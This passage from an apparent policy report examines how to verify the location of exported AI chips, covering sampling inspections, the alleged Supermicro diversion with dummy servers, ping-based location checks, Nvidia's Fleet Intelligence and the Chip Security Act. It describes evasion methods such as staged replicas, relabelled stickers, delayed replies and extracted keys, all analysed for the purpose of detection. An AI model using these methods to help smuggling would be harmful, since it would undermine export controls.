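The formula also assumes that each pick is independent, but thieves and smugglers take whole servers. An inspector who opens eight servers sees 64 chips, but if 5 percent of the servers are gone, the chance of noticing is only about 34 percent, the same as for eight independent picks. The choice of sites matters even more. If a company has 20 equal data centers and has emptied one of them, checking 60 chips at a single randomly chosen site would catch it one time in 20. Spreading the 60 picks over all the sites would restore the 95 percent chance of noticing, but would require many more flights.

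An inspector who finds nothing wrong with 60 chips can conclude only that the missing share is probably below 5 percent. If the company has 100,000 chips, up to 5,000 could still have gone to China, twice as many as in the Malaysian shell company case.

### The Supermicro case

The U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology* (March 2026) describes the best-documented attempt to fool chip inspectors, the alleged diversion of servers made by Supermicro.

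Prosecutors charged Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, a co-founder and board member of Supermicro; Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang, a manager in its Taiwan office; and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun, an outside broker whom they call a "fixer". They say Liaw and Chang had executives at a Southeast Asian company order servers as if it would use them itself. That company bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025. Supermicro often assembled them in the United States and sent them through Taiwan to the buyer, which had a logistics firm repack them in unmarked boxes and ship them to China. At least $510 million worth allegedly went to China between late April and mid-May 2025. At the case's overall ratio of chips to dollars, that would be about 16,000 chips.

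Supermicro's compliance staff became suspicious as the orders grew, and they put holds on shipments and began audits, according to *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026), a summary of the indictment. Liaw and Chang allegedly worked to lift the holds. False leases made it look as if the buyer had enough data center space for everything it had ordered.

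To hide from auditors that the servers were already in China, the defendants allegedly staged thousands of dummies, or non-working replicas, in the warehouses where the buyer was supposed to be storing its stock. Supermicro audited one of these warehouses in August 2025, and some of the same dummies were used again for a Commerce Department inspection in December. Security cameras allegedly recorded Sun and another broker preparing them beforehand, using the hair dryer to move labels and serial number stickers and repacking the dummies in Supermicro boxes.

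The Justice Department doesn't say whether the Commerce officer was fooled during the December inspection or whether anyone tried to turn on a machine. The indictment also accuses Sun of lying to the officer during the visit, according to AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026).

Under a deal with prosecutors, Sun pleaded guilty on October 8, 2026, to four counts, including conspiracies to break the export controls and to obstruct justice, and the court will sentence him in September 2027 (Constantin, 2026, *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*). Liaw has pleaded not guilty, and his trial is set for March 2027 (Gerut, 2026, *Supermicro investigation clears CEO in alleged $2.5 billion smuggling scheme*). Chang has not appeared in court. The charges against Liaw and Chang remain allegations. Prosecutors haven't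 charged Supermicro, and an inquiry led by its independent directors reported in August that it had found no evidence that current senior managers knew of the scheme.

### Switching the machines on

Inspectors could read 10,000 stickers without detecting dummy servers that carry real ones, but they would detect a dummy as soon as they plugged it in. When most of the stock is gone, as in the alleged diversion, they would need to test only a few boxes. If nine out of ten boxes in a warehouse hold dummies, powering up the contents of three boxes picked at random would expose the scheme 99.9 percent of the time.

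If a machine starts, the inspector can also confirm its identity by sending each chip a random number and checking the signature it returns against the chip's factory key. This would reveal working servers borrowed from another site for the day. The inspector should run the check from their own equipment, since the owner could make their software report false results.

The main objection to testing chips in a warehouse is that an ordinary one has neither the power nor the cooling to run a row of servers. A new eight-chip server can draw about ten kilowatts, roughly as much as several electric ovens. An owner could also reasonably refuse to unpack delicate equipment. But an inspector could test three or four boxes in most warehouses, or seal them and have them taken to a building with enough power. And because AI chips lose value quickly, a buyer who leaves hundreds of millions of dollars'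 worth in boxes for months should have to explain why. These problems mostly don't arise in a working data center, where the machines are already running.

### Announced or surprise visits

The staging in December 2025 depended on the brokers knowing that inspectors were coming. A surprise visit would have left them no night to prepare, but it wouldn't have exposed the dummies that had been on the shelves since August. Surprise visits therefore work best when combined with a power test.

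Surprise visits have drawbacks. The only person with the keys may be away, and data center operators who hold other companies' data have good reason to turn strangers away. An American officer also can't simply walk into a building in Malaysia. A reasonable compromise is to announce the visit a day or two ahead but keep secret which chips will be checked until the inspector is in the room. The owner can then arrange access and escorts but has to have every server ready for inspection. Sellers could write such short-notice visits into their contracts, so that refusing one would be a breach.

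BIS and the State Department mostly visit sites that look risky, where they are most likely to find a problem. But a regulator that visits only suspicious sites never learns how common diversion is elsewhere, and a buyer with clean paperwork can expect no visit.

Picking some sites at random would fix both problems. If inspectors visited 100 randomly chosen sites and found chips missing at three, they could say with some confidence that chips were missing at between about 1 and 9 percent of all sites. That's a wide range, but it would come from inspectors' own counts, whereas Epoch AI had to base its detection rate on data from other crimes. Setting aside perhaps a fifth of all visits for random sites seems worthwhile to get a better estimate.

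### Who pays the inspector

Sellers are responsible for most chip audits today, and they earn money when the buyer passes. In the Supermicro case, the company's compliance staff seem to have taken the job seriously, since they stopped shipments that were bringing in a lot of revenue. Prosecutors say the trouble came from the sales side, where Chang managed the auditors' access to the buyer's premises and arranged for a "friendly" auditor.

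In 2024 a Supermicro director reviewed 11 export transactions and found no sign of diversion, although Gerut points out that the alleged scheme was already running. If a fifth of the company's export deals had been diversions, even a random sample that small would have had about a 91 percent chance of including at least one. A larger sample might not have helped, because a review of transactions depends on their paperwork, and prosecutors say the defendants forged it.

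Government inspectors can have conflicts of interest too. BIS lets staff of the International Trade Administration, a Commerce Department agency that promotes American exports, carry out some of its checks on firearms. GAO warned in 2025 that without guidance for these staff, BIS couldn't be confident that they were qualified or impartial.

Private auditors will probably have to do some of the chip inspections, because there are too few officials. It would be easier to trust the auditors' independence if the regulator assigned them and paid them from a fund that all chip buyers contribute to, so that no auditor depended on pleasing a client. Officials should also repeat some of the audits, chosen at random. If they repeated a tenth, an auditor who did 20 a year would have an 88 percent chance of having at least one checked. This would make it risky to approve a room full of dummy chips, even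 for an auditor whom nobody suspects.

### How many visits BIS can make

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) completed 1,840 end-use checks in 73 countries in fiscal year 2025, according to its *Annual Report to Congress*. All but 54 took place after the goods had shipped. Export control officers based abroad carried out about 88 percent of them. BIS had only 12 such officers in June 2025 (Axios, 2025), so each must have handled about 135 checks a year, or two to three a week, often in several countries.

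The number has since grown to 25 enforcement officials overseas, according to Kessler (2026) in *FY27 BIS Budget*, his testimony to Congress as head of the agency. He asked for money to raise it to 65. The request would increase the enforcement budget from $122 million to $301 million. Kessler said the staff had more cases and leads than they could handle.

At the 2025 rate per officer, 25 officers could make about 3,400 checks a year and 65 could make about 8,800. But these checks cover everything BIS controls, from machine tools to guns, and in 2023 Grunewald and Fist proposed having 30 inspectors abroad for chips alone. Chip checks also take longer than most. Confirming that a factory still has its machine tool may take an hour, while sampling and testing servers across a large data center could take a small team several days.

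Inspection is easier because the biggest sites hold most of the chips. If 500 sites outside the United States held controlled chips (a made-up number, since nobody has published a list), visiting each once a year would take about a quarter as many checks as BIS made in 2025. That is a lot for one product, but possible. Small buyers are harder to inspect. Checking two servers takes the same flight as checking 2,000, so BIS will never visit most of the firms that buy a few machines at a time, and a smuggler can split a large order among them. Any regular check on those chips would have to work without a visit.

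## Checking remotely where a chip is

Unlike a pistol or a box of pills, a running AI chip can reply to a message. Phones can too, and phone networks already use this to block stolen ones. As IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* explains, each phone transmits a unique number when it joins a network, and the network refuses the phone if that number is on a list of stolen phones.

Export officials need to know roughly where a chip is as well as which chip it is. They can time its reply to a short message, called a ping, to find the farthest it could be from the sender. Researchers call this *ping-based location verification*.

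### How timing a reply limits the distance

Suppose a cloud company says one of its chips is in Kuala Lumpur, and BIS or Nvidia has a trusted server in Singapore, about 320 km away.

1. The server sends the chip a new random number and starts its own clock.
2. The chip signs the number with the secret key inside it and sends the result back.
3. The server stops the clock and checks the signature, which confirms which chip replied.
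4. The server converts the time into a distance.

Light travels through glass fiber at about 200 km per millisecond, and no signal in the cable can go faster. The message has to reach the chip and come back, so

farthest possible distance = 200 km × round-trip time in milliseconds ÷ 2.

A chip that replies in 3 milliseconds is therefore within 300 km of the server, and each extra millisecond adds another 100 km.

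| Reply time to Singapore | Farthest the chip can be | What it means for a chip declared in Kuala Lumpur |
|---|---|---|
| 3 ms | 300 km | The chip is closer to Singapore than the owner said |
| 5 ms | 500 km | It could be in Kuala Lumpur and can't be in China |
| 15 ms | 1,500 km | It could be in several countries, but not in China |
| 30 ms | 3,000 km | It could be in Kuala Lumpur or in Shenzhen, about 2,600 km away |

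Hainan island, the nearest place in China likely to have a data center, is nearly 2,000 km from Singapore, so a chip that replies to a server in Singapore in less than 19 milliseconds can't be in China. Such a reply also rules out other forbidden destinations, which is useful because smugglers don't only supply China. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* cites a Bloomberg report that more than 8,000 AI chips, worth $300 million, reached Russia through an Indian pharmaceutical company.

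A fast reply is much stronger evidence of where a chip is than a slow one. Cables seldom run in a straight line, and routers and the chip itself add time, so a chip in Kuala Lumpur might take 8 milliseconds to reply even if nobody delays its reply. An owner can also hold a reply back, which makes the chip look farther away. Nobody can make it look nearer by replying early, because the chip can't sign the random number before the number arrives. The 30-millisecond reply in the table is therefore consistent with the chip being in Shenzhen but doesn't show that it is there.

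According to IAPS, showing that a chip isn't in a restricted country takes less precision and is much easier than finding a chip that could be anywhere. IAPS thinks chipmakers should probably add the first capability as soon as possible, but it lists several unsolved problems with the second. Even the first gets difficult near a border. For a data center in northern Vietnam that is 100 km from China, only a reply within 1 millisecond would show that a chip isn't in China, so the trusted server would have to be very close.

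### Stolen keys and faster cables

The distance limit holds only if the chip's secret key has never left the chip. If somebody extracted the key, another computer near the trusted server could reply on time while the chip ran in Shenzhen. Each chip has its own key, so a smuggler with 2,400 chips would have to extract each key separately, unless one flaw exposed all the keys.

The limit also depends on the speed the regulator assumes. The formula above uses the top speed in fiber. A regulator could get a tighter estimate of the distance from typical internet delays, because ordinary traffic is slower. But IAPS warns that a private line on unused cable, known as dark fiber, is faster than ordinary traffic, so a chip connected to one could look nearer than it is.

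Radio signals are even faster, covering about 300 km per millisecond in air, so a cautious regulator would allow 150 km for each millisecond of round trip. A 3-millisecond reply would then show that the chip is within 450 km of the server, which still rules out China if the server is in Singapore.

IAPS expects the method to deter most smugglers but says technically advanced ones could still manipulate it. Those presumably include the Chinese government but not a broker in Shenzhen who sells 200 chips a year.

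### Chips that don't reply

A chip that doesn't reply may be in China, with an owner who blocks the message, but it may also be broken, switched off, still in its crate, or in a data center that the owner keeps off the internet for security. A missing reply gives an inspector a reason to ask questions, but a regulator that treated every missing reply as diversion would soon have the same trouble with false alerts as Europe's pharmacies.

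The pattern of missing replies is more useful. If eight chips at a site with 2,400 stop replying, a server has probably failed. If all 2,400 stop in the same week, somebody should call the owner that day. With daily pings in the Malaysian shell company case, BIS would have seen the H100s reply from the rented data center and then all stop, or never reply if nobody had plugged them in. Either way, BIS would have had a lead within weeks of the sale.

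Location pings work only if BIS knows which chips should reply and who should have them, so BIS also needs something like the registry or the resale notices that Grunewald and Fist propose. IAPS also wants to combine pings with a registry, because a registry would make it much harder and more expensive to fake the locations of many chips.

A change in a chip's reply time is another clue to its location. A chip that has always replied in 5 milliseconds and now takes 9 may have moved, though a change in the network could also cause the delay.

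### How pings compare with other methods

*Tracking AI Chips* (2026), a study that Feldgoise described to Tavenner, compares ways to check a chip's location. Feldgoise wrote it with Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen, colleagues at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). They sorted the methods into five types: physical inspections, mail-in inspections, video inspections, inventory management tools, and geolocation, which includes satellite positioning, clues from nearby networks, and pings. They judged each method by whether it was verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable.

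Only physical inspections and pings met all four criteria. Every other method fell short on security, and some also fell short on verifiability or accuracy. IAPS's figures show why the more precise kinds of geolocation fail.

| Method | Typical precision | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite positioning (GPS) | 3 to 100 meters | Weak signal indoors, and equipment costing about $200 can fake it |
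| Nearby phone masts and wifi | 50 to 500 meters | Relies on insecure public networks and usually needs an added antenna |
| Ping timing | 10 to 1,000 km | Imprecise, and needs trusted servers in many places |

The least precise of the three methods is the only one that is hard to fake, because it doesn't rely on a signal the owner can imitate.

The CSET researchers also simulated more than 10 million scenarios to compare pings with physical inspections, modeling what each method would cost and how many diverted chips it could be expected to detect. Inspections did not detect more diverted chips per dollar than pings in any scenario.

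The costs make remote checks plausible. IAPS has estimated that a network of trusted servers near the world's major data centers would take 100 to 500 machines at about $25,000 a year each, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year in total, according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. IAPS's own paper puts a software-only scheme at under $1 million for several years, probably because ruling out China takes far fewer servers. By comparison, if three inspectors who each cost $300,000 a year spent a week at each of 500 foreign sites, the made-up figure from the discussion of inspections, one round of visits would cost about $9 million. For similar money, the servers could ping every connected chip every day, including those of small buyers whom no inspector will ever visit.

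The 10 million scenarios could still all share a wrong assumption. Any such comparison depends on how many diverted chips would still reply and how quickly BIS would follow up on the ones that didn't. Nobody has good data on either, since no regulator has run a scheme like this. If smugglers kept their chips offline, pings would produce only a list of silent chips, and BIS would still have to pay for visits to find out which were broken and which were stolen. The CSET researchers recommend keeping inspections as a supplement, especially for following up leads.

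Feldgoise told Tavenner that pings have serious limitations. CSET puts their accuracy at about 20 miles at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026), which relies on a report by Tech Times. A ping takes about a third of a millisecond to travel 20 miles and back. At that precision, pings can't reliably tell neighboring data centers apart, and they might not separate a site in Singapore from one in Johor Bahru, just across the water in Malaysia. They also can't show who is using a chip, so they would miss rentals to Chinese companies. Voltgrid News adds that well-resourced adversaries could make a chip appear to be in a permitted location.

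### Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence software

Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence software, introduced in 2025, already does part of this job. Nvidia says it now covers more than 100,000 data center GPUs. The software is free, according to Martin's *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (2026). It uses the servers' operating data and communication delays to judge whether a chip is where it should be, as EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) describes.

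Nvidia has been making this option mandatory. In early November 2026, Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* relayed a report that cloud providers in Southeast Asia would have to join Nvidia's monitoring program to qualify as official partners. The November 30 announcement covers every neocloud outside the United States.

A total of 100,000 chips is fewer than the 136,000 or so that Megaspeed alone had imported by November 2025. Nvidia hasn't said how many chips it has sold in all, so nobody outside the company can work out what share the software covers. Voltgrid News points out that Nvidia also hasn't said when neoclouds must comply, which chips the rule includes or what happens to a company that refuses. Nor has Nvidia said whether BIS will see the data outside an audit.

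Another gap is that Fleet Intelligence relies on signed replies, which Nvidia supports only on its Blackwell and newer Vera Rubin chips, according to Voltgrid News. That would leave out the 2,400 H100s in the Malaysian case and most of the chips smuggled in 2024. The hardware doesn't seem to be the obstacle, because Transformer reports a successful demonstration of ping-based checks on H100s. A later software update could perhaps add support for them.

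The rule also covers only neoclouds, so it doesn't apply to distributors or to front companies that pose as manufacturers or universities. Because customers run the software themselves, a dishonest customer could install it on 900 servers and leave out the 100 it has sold. An auditor would notice only by comparing the software's list with the sellers' records. Nvidia says it will continue to check products at customers' sites after delivery, which would help if its staff bring those records.

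### Trackers hidden in shipments

Pings can't locate a chip in transit, because it is switched off, but a tracker hidden in the shipment can. In August 2025 Reuters reported, citing two people with direct knowledge, that American officials had secretly put location trackers in some shipments of advanced chips they considered likely to end up in China. Reason's *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control* (2025) names Dell, Supermicro, Nvidia and AMD, another American chip designer, among the makers of the goods.

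A hidden tracker needs no cooperation from the chip's owner. But it follows the box or server it sits in, so like a shipping label it can be separated from the chip, and it stops being useful once somebody unpacks the goods and finds it. Officials also have to suspect a shipment before it leaves, and each tracker covers only one shipment. Trackers therefore suit investigations that have already begun. For example, they could show that servers sold to a Malaysian company had gone straight on to Hong Kong, which BIS might otherwise learn only when an inspector found an empty warehouse.

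### The Chip Security Act

No US law requires anyone to check where an exported AI chip is. The Chip Security Act would change that. Senator Tom Cotton introduced it in May 2025, and Representatives Bill Huizenga and Bill Foster were among those who introduced a matching bill in the House. The 2025 version gave chipmakers 180 days to comply, according to Transformer. It also required exporters to report credible evidence of diversion, tampering or unauthorized use, as CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* describes. (CSIS is a Washington think tank.)

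The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a revised Chip Security Act by 42 votes to 0 in March 2026. The text, which Rehman (2026) quotes in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, would give the Commerce Secretary one year after the bill becomes law to require that covered chips have a "chip security mechanism" that allows reliable checks for diversion. The requirement would apply to chips that are exported, re-exported or transferred within a foreign country. That would include chips in servers built abroad, but it seems to leave out chips already abroad that stay where they are.

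The mechanism can be software, firmware (the basic software built into a device), hardware or a physical measure. Pings would qualify, and so would "periodic on-site audits or inventories" at the approved destination. Rehman says that any one of about four options would be enough and that Commerce decides which. The Heritage Foundation's *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem*, which supports the bill, says that companies choose. Both could be right if Commerce approves several methods and lets each company pick one.

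Rehman, a blogger who claims no legal experience, objects that the word "periodic" doesn't require the random or short-notice visits that nuclear inspectors use. The alleged staging in the Supermicro case suggests the objection is sound. The text would allow but not require Commerce to insist on surprise visits.

In July 2026, supporters in Congress moved to add the Chip Security Act and two other export control measures to the annual defense bill, and Beijing denounced the plan, according to *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026). On December 3, Tim Scott gave the last approval they needed. He had not signaled support for the measures before, according to a Politico report quoted in Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Congress has passed a defense bill every year for more than half a century, so the act now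 has a good chance of becoming law. Negotiators hadn't published the final text when Faisal wrote on December 4.

Faisal describes the agreed version as requiring "location tracking or inventory monitoring". If the final text offers that choice, the law's effectiveness depends on what counts as inventory monitoring. A physical count by an independent inspector would meet the CSET researchers' four criteria, but an inventory management tool wouldn't, because they judged such tools insecure. If the law accepts these tools, a company could comply using a method that a competent smuggler could get around. The cheapest method that Commerce accepts will probably become the most common.

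### The dispute over feasibility

Chip companies have mostly argued that the technology isn't ready. In July 2025 the Semiconductor Industry Association and TechNet, another industry group, asked the House committee for a full review of technical feasibility before any legislation. In March 2026 the association, whose members include Nvidia, called the bill's tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible", according to Bot Mutiny's *Rep. Foster Says Nvidia Privately Told Him It Could Implement Chip Tracking* (2026), which summarizes an MIT Technology Review article.

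Foster gave the magazine a different account. He said Nvidia's representatives had told him privately that the company could technically do what the bill requires. "They never put anything in writing," he said, but their reaction was "yeah, of course we can do this". Nvidia didn't respond to the magazine's questions. Foster is a sponsor of the bill, so he has an obvious interest in this account, and nobody else has confirmed it. But 18 days after the article appeared, Nvidia made location software compulsory for foreign neoclouds. The company would now struggle to call the basic technology infeasible, though a legal duty that covers every customer, including those with offline data centers, is a bigger task.

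Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in 2025 that there was no evidence that anyone was diverting AI chips. But on December 3, 2026, he told Scott's committee that he believed smugglers were moving computers containing Nvidia chips (Mollman 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*).

Critics of the original 180-day deadline pointed out that a major change to a chip's design usually takes two to three years. James Petrie, a security expert at the Future of Life Institute, replied that, according to Nvidia's documentation, its processors already contain the necessary key, so a firmware update would be enough. (Petrie was quoted in Transformer, whose publisher receives donations from the institute.) IAPS has estimated that an update could take as little as six months. It also chose its near-term verification methods on the basis that each would take about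 a year to introduce, which matches the deadline in the committee's text. The one-year deadline looks reasonable for recent Nvidia chips, but other designers' chips may need longer.

Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* objects more broadly that real-time tracking isn't feasible at scale, and that a chip's location means little unless officials also know who controls the chip. The first point is a weak objection to pings, which need only an occasional reply. The second point is right, and CSET agrees. But an official who knows that 2,000 chips are still in Singapore can at least start asking who is using them.

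### The dispute over security

Nvidia has also objected publicly that a tracking feature could make its chips less secure. Its slogan was "No backdoors. No kill switches. No spyware." A backdoor is a hidden way into a system, and a kill switch lets someone disable a device remotely. If a chip had either, a hacker or a hostile government might learn to use it.

CAIS Action Fund, which campaigns for AI safety laws, replies in *The Chip Security Act* that the bill "explicitly forbids these mechanisms". That overstates what the bill does. The passage it quotes only bars reading the Act as requiring a mechanism that could hinder the chip's functions, such as a kill switch or geofencing, which would stop a chip from working outside a permitted area. The bill would leave chipmakers free to add a kill switch and the government free to ask for one under another law.

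A ping by itself doesn't need any of this, and the server never sees the owner's data or models. IAPS describes the method as a way for owners to prove a claim about a chip's rough location without invasive monitoring. Some risk remains, since new firmware can contain bugs, and whoever runs the trusted servers will build up a list of where the world's AI chips are.

Foreign buyers may worry more about what location checks could lead to, and they have some reason to. The same IAPS paper discusses features that would disable or slow a chip if officials couldn't verify its location, much as printer makers lock cartridges to a region. It treats this as a possible later step, and the bill wouldn't require it. But once officials can reliably tell where each chip is, it would be much easier to require that those in the wrong place be switched off.

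### The dispute over lost sales

Opponents fear that buyers who distrust American tracking will choose Chinese chips. Transformer says this would make the policy self-defeating, since the US government also wants the world to depend on American AI hardware. CSIS asks whether built-in controls would preserve global trust in US technology.

Supporters answer that sales would suffer more without location checks. CAIS Action Fund argues that without them, BIS has to choose between broad restrictions, which push customers toward Chinese suppliers, and looser rules, which let smugglers take more chips. With reliable checks, BIS could approve more exports. The license requirements it imposed in November are an example of broad restrictions, and an honest Malaysian cloud company might well prefer a daily ping to a license application.

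This argument depends on BIS loosening its rules in return, which nothing in the committee text quoted by Rehman requires. A company could have to accept the pings and still apply for a license. Commerce could remove much of this doubt by promising faster licensing, or an exemption from it, to buyers whose chips reply reliably.

Neither side has measured how many buyers would leave, and buyers currently have few good alternatives. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, another think tank, told Transformer in 2025 that location checks make sense only while the US government cares about restricting China's access to chips, and that its interest might not last. Congress now seems to care more than it did then, since one of the other two bills in the defense package would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months.

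Nvidia's new rule will provide some of the missing evidence on whether location checks drive customers away. The industry's warnings will be difficult to defend if neoclouds in Malaysia and Indonesia install Fleet Intelligence and keep ordering chips, but much more credible if several of them switch to Huawei.

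## Getting answers from other countries

If laptop 214 turns up in a school across town, the clerk can call and ask who brought it in. But the other school doesn't have to answer, and the clerk can't search its cupboards. Police and export officials face the same limit when they need answers from another country. ATF can order a gun dealer in Ohio to show its records, but not a wholesaler in Austria. BIS might learn from pings that 2,000 chips in Malaysia have stopped responding, but only the Malaysian authorities can force entry to the data center.

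### What the gun agreements ask of governments

Two UN agreements deal with tracing guns across borders. The General Assembly adopted the more detailed one, the *International Instrument to Enable States to Identify and Trace* (the International Tracing Instrument), in December 2005. It defines tracing as following a gun from its manufacture or import to the point where it became illicit. Ordinary American traces cover less, since ATF usually stops at the first retail buyer.

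Governments that follow the instrument make sure that every new gun carries either the maker's name, the country where it was made and a serial number, or a coded symbol that identifies the country. They keep manufacturing records for at least 30 years and all other records, including those of imports and exports, for at least 20. When another government sends a trace request, they acknowledge it "within a reasonable time" and reply promptly with what they know.

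American gun dealers have 24 hours to answer a trace request, but the UN's International Tracing Instrument sets no deadline for governments. It also lets a government delay, limit or refuse an answer to protect a criminal investigation, confidential information or national security, as long as it explains why. The national security exception could cover most of the arms deals an investigator would want to ask about.

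These commitments are political, so a government that ignores them doesn't violate a treaty. According to Small Arms Survey (2006), a research project in Geneva, many governments at a UN conference in 2001 supported negotiating a legally binding tracing agreement, but the conference recommended only a study of whether a tracing agreement was feasible.

The other agreement, the UN Firearms Protocol of 2001, is a treaty and binds the countries that join it. The United States hasn't.

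| | International Tracing Instrument | Firearms Protocol |
|---|---|---|
| Legal force | Political commitment | Binding on members |
| Marking guns at import | "To the extent possible" | Required |
| Keeping records | 30 years for manufacturing, 20 for the rest | At least 10 years |
| Guns that one government sends another | Covered | Not covered |

An import mark lets an investigator start tracing a gun from the last country that imported it instead of from the factory, which can skip decades of paperwork. The protocol is legally binding, but in a later chapter on tracing guns in war zones, Small Arms Survey found that few of the 74 countries that had signed it marked the guns they imported.

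### How often governments answer

The UN Security Council appoints panels of experts to investigate breaches of its arms embargoes. In 2006 and 2007, governments responded to only about 30 percent of the panels' trace requests, according to the same chapter.

Poor records prevent many other traces from starting. UN and related programs collected about 330,000 weapons from former fighters and others between 1998 and 2008. Small Arms Survey reviewed some 28,000 of the records, from Liberia, Kosovo and the Republic of the Congo, and judged 75 percent of them too vague for a trace. Staff in Liberia had recorded 6,839 guns only as "AK-47" with a serial number. Several countries make rifles that look like an AK-47, and their serial numbers can overlap.

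If both figures applied to the same set of guns, an investigator could send a usable request for a quarter of them and get a response for 30 percent of those, or about one gun in 13 overall. The actual rate for UN panels is probably higher, because a panel chooses guns it can describe well.

The clerical part of this problem is easy to fix. Small Arms Survey recommends that staff copy down every mark on a gun, whether or not they understand it, and take a photograph for an expert to read later. Anyone who finds a suspect AI server could do the same with the labels on its boards.

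Getting governments to share information is harder. *The International Tracing Instrument*, a study by UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, lists it as a persistent obstacle, along with marking and record-keeping.

Private investigators sometimes do better by going to the battlefield and then asking the manufacturer directly. Conflict Armament Research, a British organization that does this, traced an anti-tank missile that Islamic State had used in Iraq to a factory in the European Union. The factory's country had exported the missile to the United States, which supplied it to a group fighting in Syria. It reached Islamic State within two months of leaving the factory. Recent items are easier to trace because their sellers are still in business and still have the paperwork.

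### Serbian rifles in Liberia

In 2003, a UN panel made a trace in Liberia that Small Arms Survey calls a textbook example and a rare success. The panel was investigating breaches of an arms embargo the Security Council had imposed in March 2001.

1. Its members noticed large numbers of M70 assault rifles, made by the Serbian company Zastava, among both government troops and rebels. The rifles stood out because most of the others in the region were older.
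2. They copied the serial numbers from some of the rifles and sent them to the Serbian defense ministry.
3. The ministry confirmed that Zastava had made the rifles in 2001 and 2002, so nearly all of them must have left the factory after the embargo began.
4. It also matched the numbers to a shipment that Temex, a Belgrade broker, had arranged. The paperwork named Nigeria as the destination.

The trace alone would have led to Nigeria, which never received the guns. The panel knew this because it had already investigated the shipment and found that the Nigerian end-user certificate, the document that names the final recipient, was a forgery. The rifles had gone straight to the forces of Liberia's president, Charles Taylor. In April 2003 Serbia said it had revoked Temex's arms trading licenses and told the country's weapons makers to stop working with it.

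The serial numbers tied particular rifles in Liberia to a specific broker and shipment, which made it hard to claim that the guns were old stock. They didn't show who had forged the certificate or how rebels fighting Taylor had obtained the same model of rifle, perhaps through capture or desertion.

The trace also depended on Serbia's willingness to hand over evidence against one of its own companies. In 2007 Russia answered a similar request about a missile found in Somalia, saying that a state company had shipped it to Eritrea in 1995. Tracing the missile further required an answer from Eritrea.

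The paperwork in the Malaysian shell company case also listed a false destination, so tracing those chips would require the same kind of outside evidence.

### Guns recovered in Mexico

Tracing works much better between Mexico and the United States, mainly because most of the records are American. ATF lets 56 police agencies in 52 other countries use eTrace, its online system, according to ATF's *Fact Sheet*. Mexico submitted 25,884 guns for tracing in 2024, and Riviera Maya News' *36 percent of firearms seized in Mexico cannot be traced* gives ATF's results:

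| Result | Guns | Share of all submitted |
|---|---|---|
| American source, buyer identified | 11,677 | 45% |
| American source, no buyer identified | 6,572 | 25% |
| Other or unknown source | 7,635 | 29% |

ATF found a buyer for 64 percent of the guns with an American source, up from about half in 2019 but below its rate of about 80 percent for guns that American police submit. Some traces failed because the serial number was damaged, the shop had closed, or the request from Mexico was incomplete.

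Mexican authorities choose which guns to submit, so the figures don't show that 70 percent of Mexico's crime guns come from the United States. Rifles rose from 27 percent of the guns submitted in 2019 to 37.5 percent in 2024, which shows that they are a growing problem.

Even a successful trace may leave Mexico with the name of someone in another country, for example Arizona in the United States, whom only American police can question. Under a joint initiative called Mission Firewall, the United States has promised more inspections and investigations on its side of the border. The two governments also plan to extend eTrace across all 32 Mexican states.

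### Medicines that cross a border

The European medicine database covers only packs on sale in the countries that share it. A wholesaler that exports a pack from the EU must first check it out of the system, as a pharmacist does when dispensing one. The database then shows that the pack has left legal trade in Europe, but not who bought it abroad. If someone smuggles the pack back into the EU, the next scan raises an alert.

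A country that leaves the system loses this protection. Great Britain left at the start of 2021, so when fake Ozempic pens turned up at British wholesalers in 2023, those firms couldn't run the scan that had exposed the pens in the EU.

American records cover a medicine only while firms trade it within the United States. An imported package enters the system when it goes on sale there, and an exported one leaves when a foreign buyer takes it. FDA can't order that buyer to keep records or answer questions, and the American and European systems don't share their data. An inspector in Ghana who finds a suspect pack would have to write to the manufacturer.

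### How far US chip law reaches

Under its export rules, the United States claims authority over AI chips almost anywhere in the world. The rules cover *exports* from the United States, *re-exports* from one foreign country to another, and *transfers* within a foreign country. They also cover many goods that never enter the United States but are made with certain American technology, software or equipment. TSMC uses all three, so BIS can treat the sale of an Nvidia server between two companies in Kuala Lumpur as a violation of American law.

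The claim is harder to enforce. BIS can fine a company or put it on the Entity List, which cuts it off from American goods. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Export restrictions expanded to more Chinese, Russian, other entities* describes one batch of additions that included two firms in Malaysia and one in Singapore. BIS gave several reasons for the batch as a whole, including misleading officials during end-use checks. These penalties are a serious threat to a server maker, but the owner of a shell company can register another one. BIS needs the local authorities for searches, seizures and arrests.

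| Place | American rule on new shipments | What local authorities do |
|---|---|---|
| Malaysia | License needed since November 2026, with an exception for American firms | Require their own permit and have seized servers |
| Singapore | The same as for Malaysia | Prosecute people who lie to sellers |
| Hong Kong | The same as for mainland China | Don't enforce other countries' unilateral controls |
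| Mainland China | License needed | Allow resale, and decide whether American inspectors may visit |

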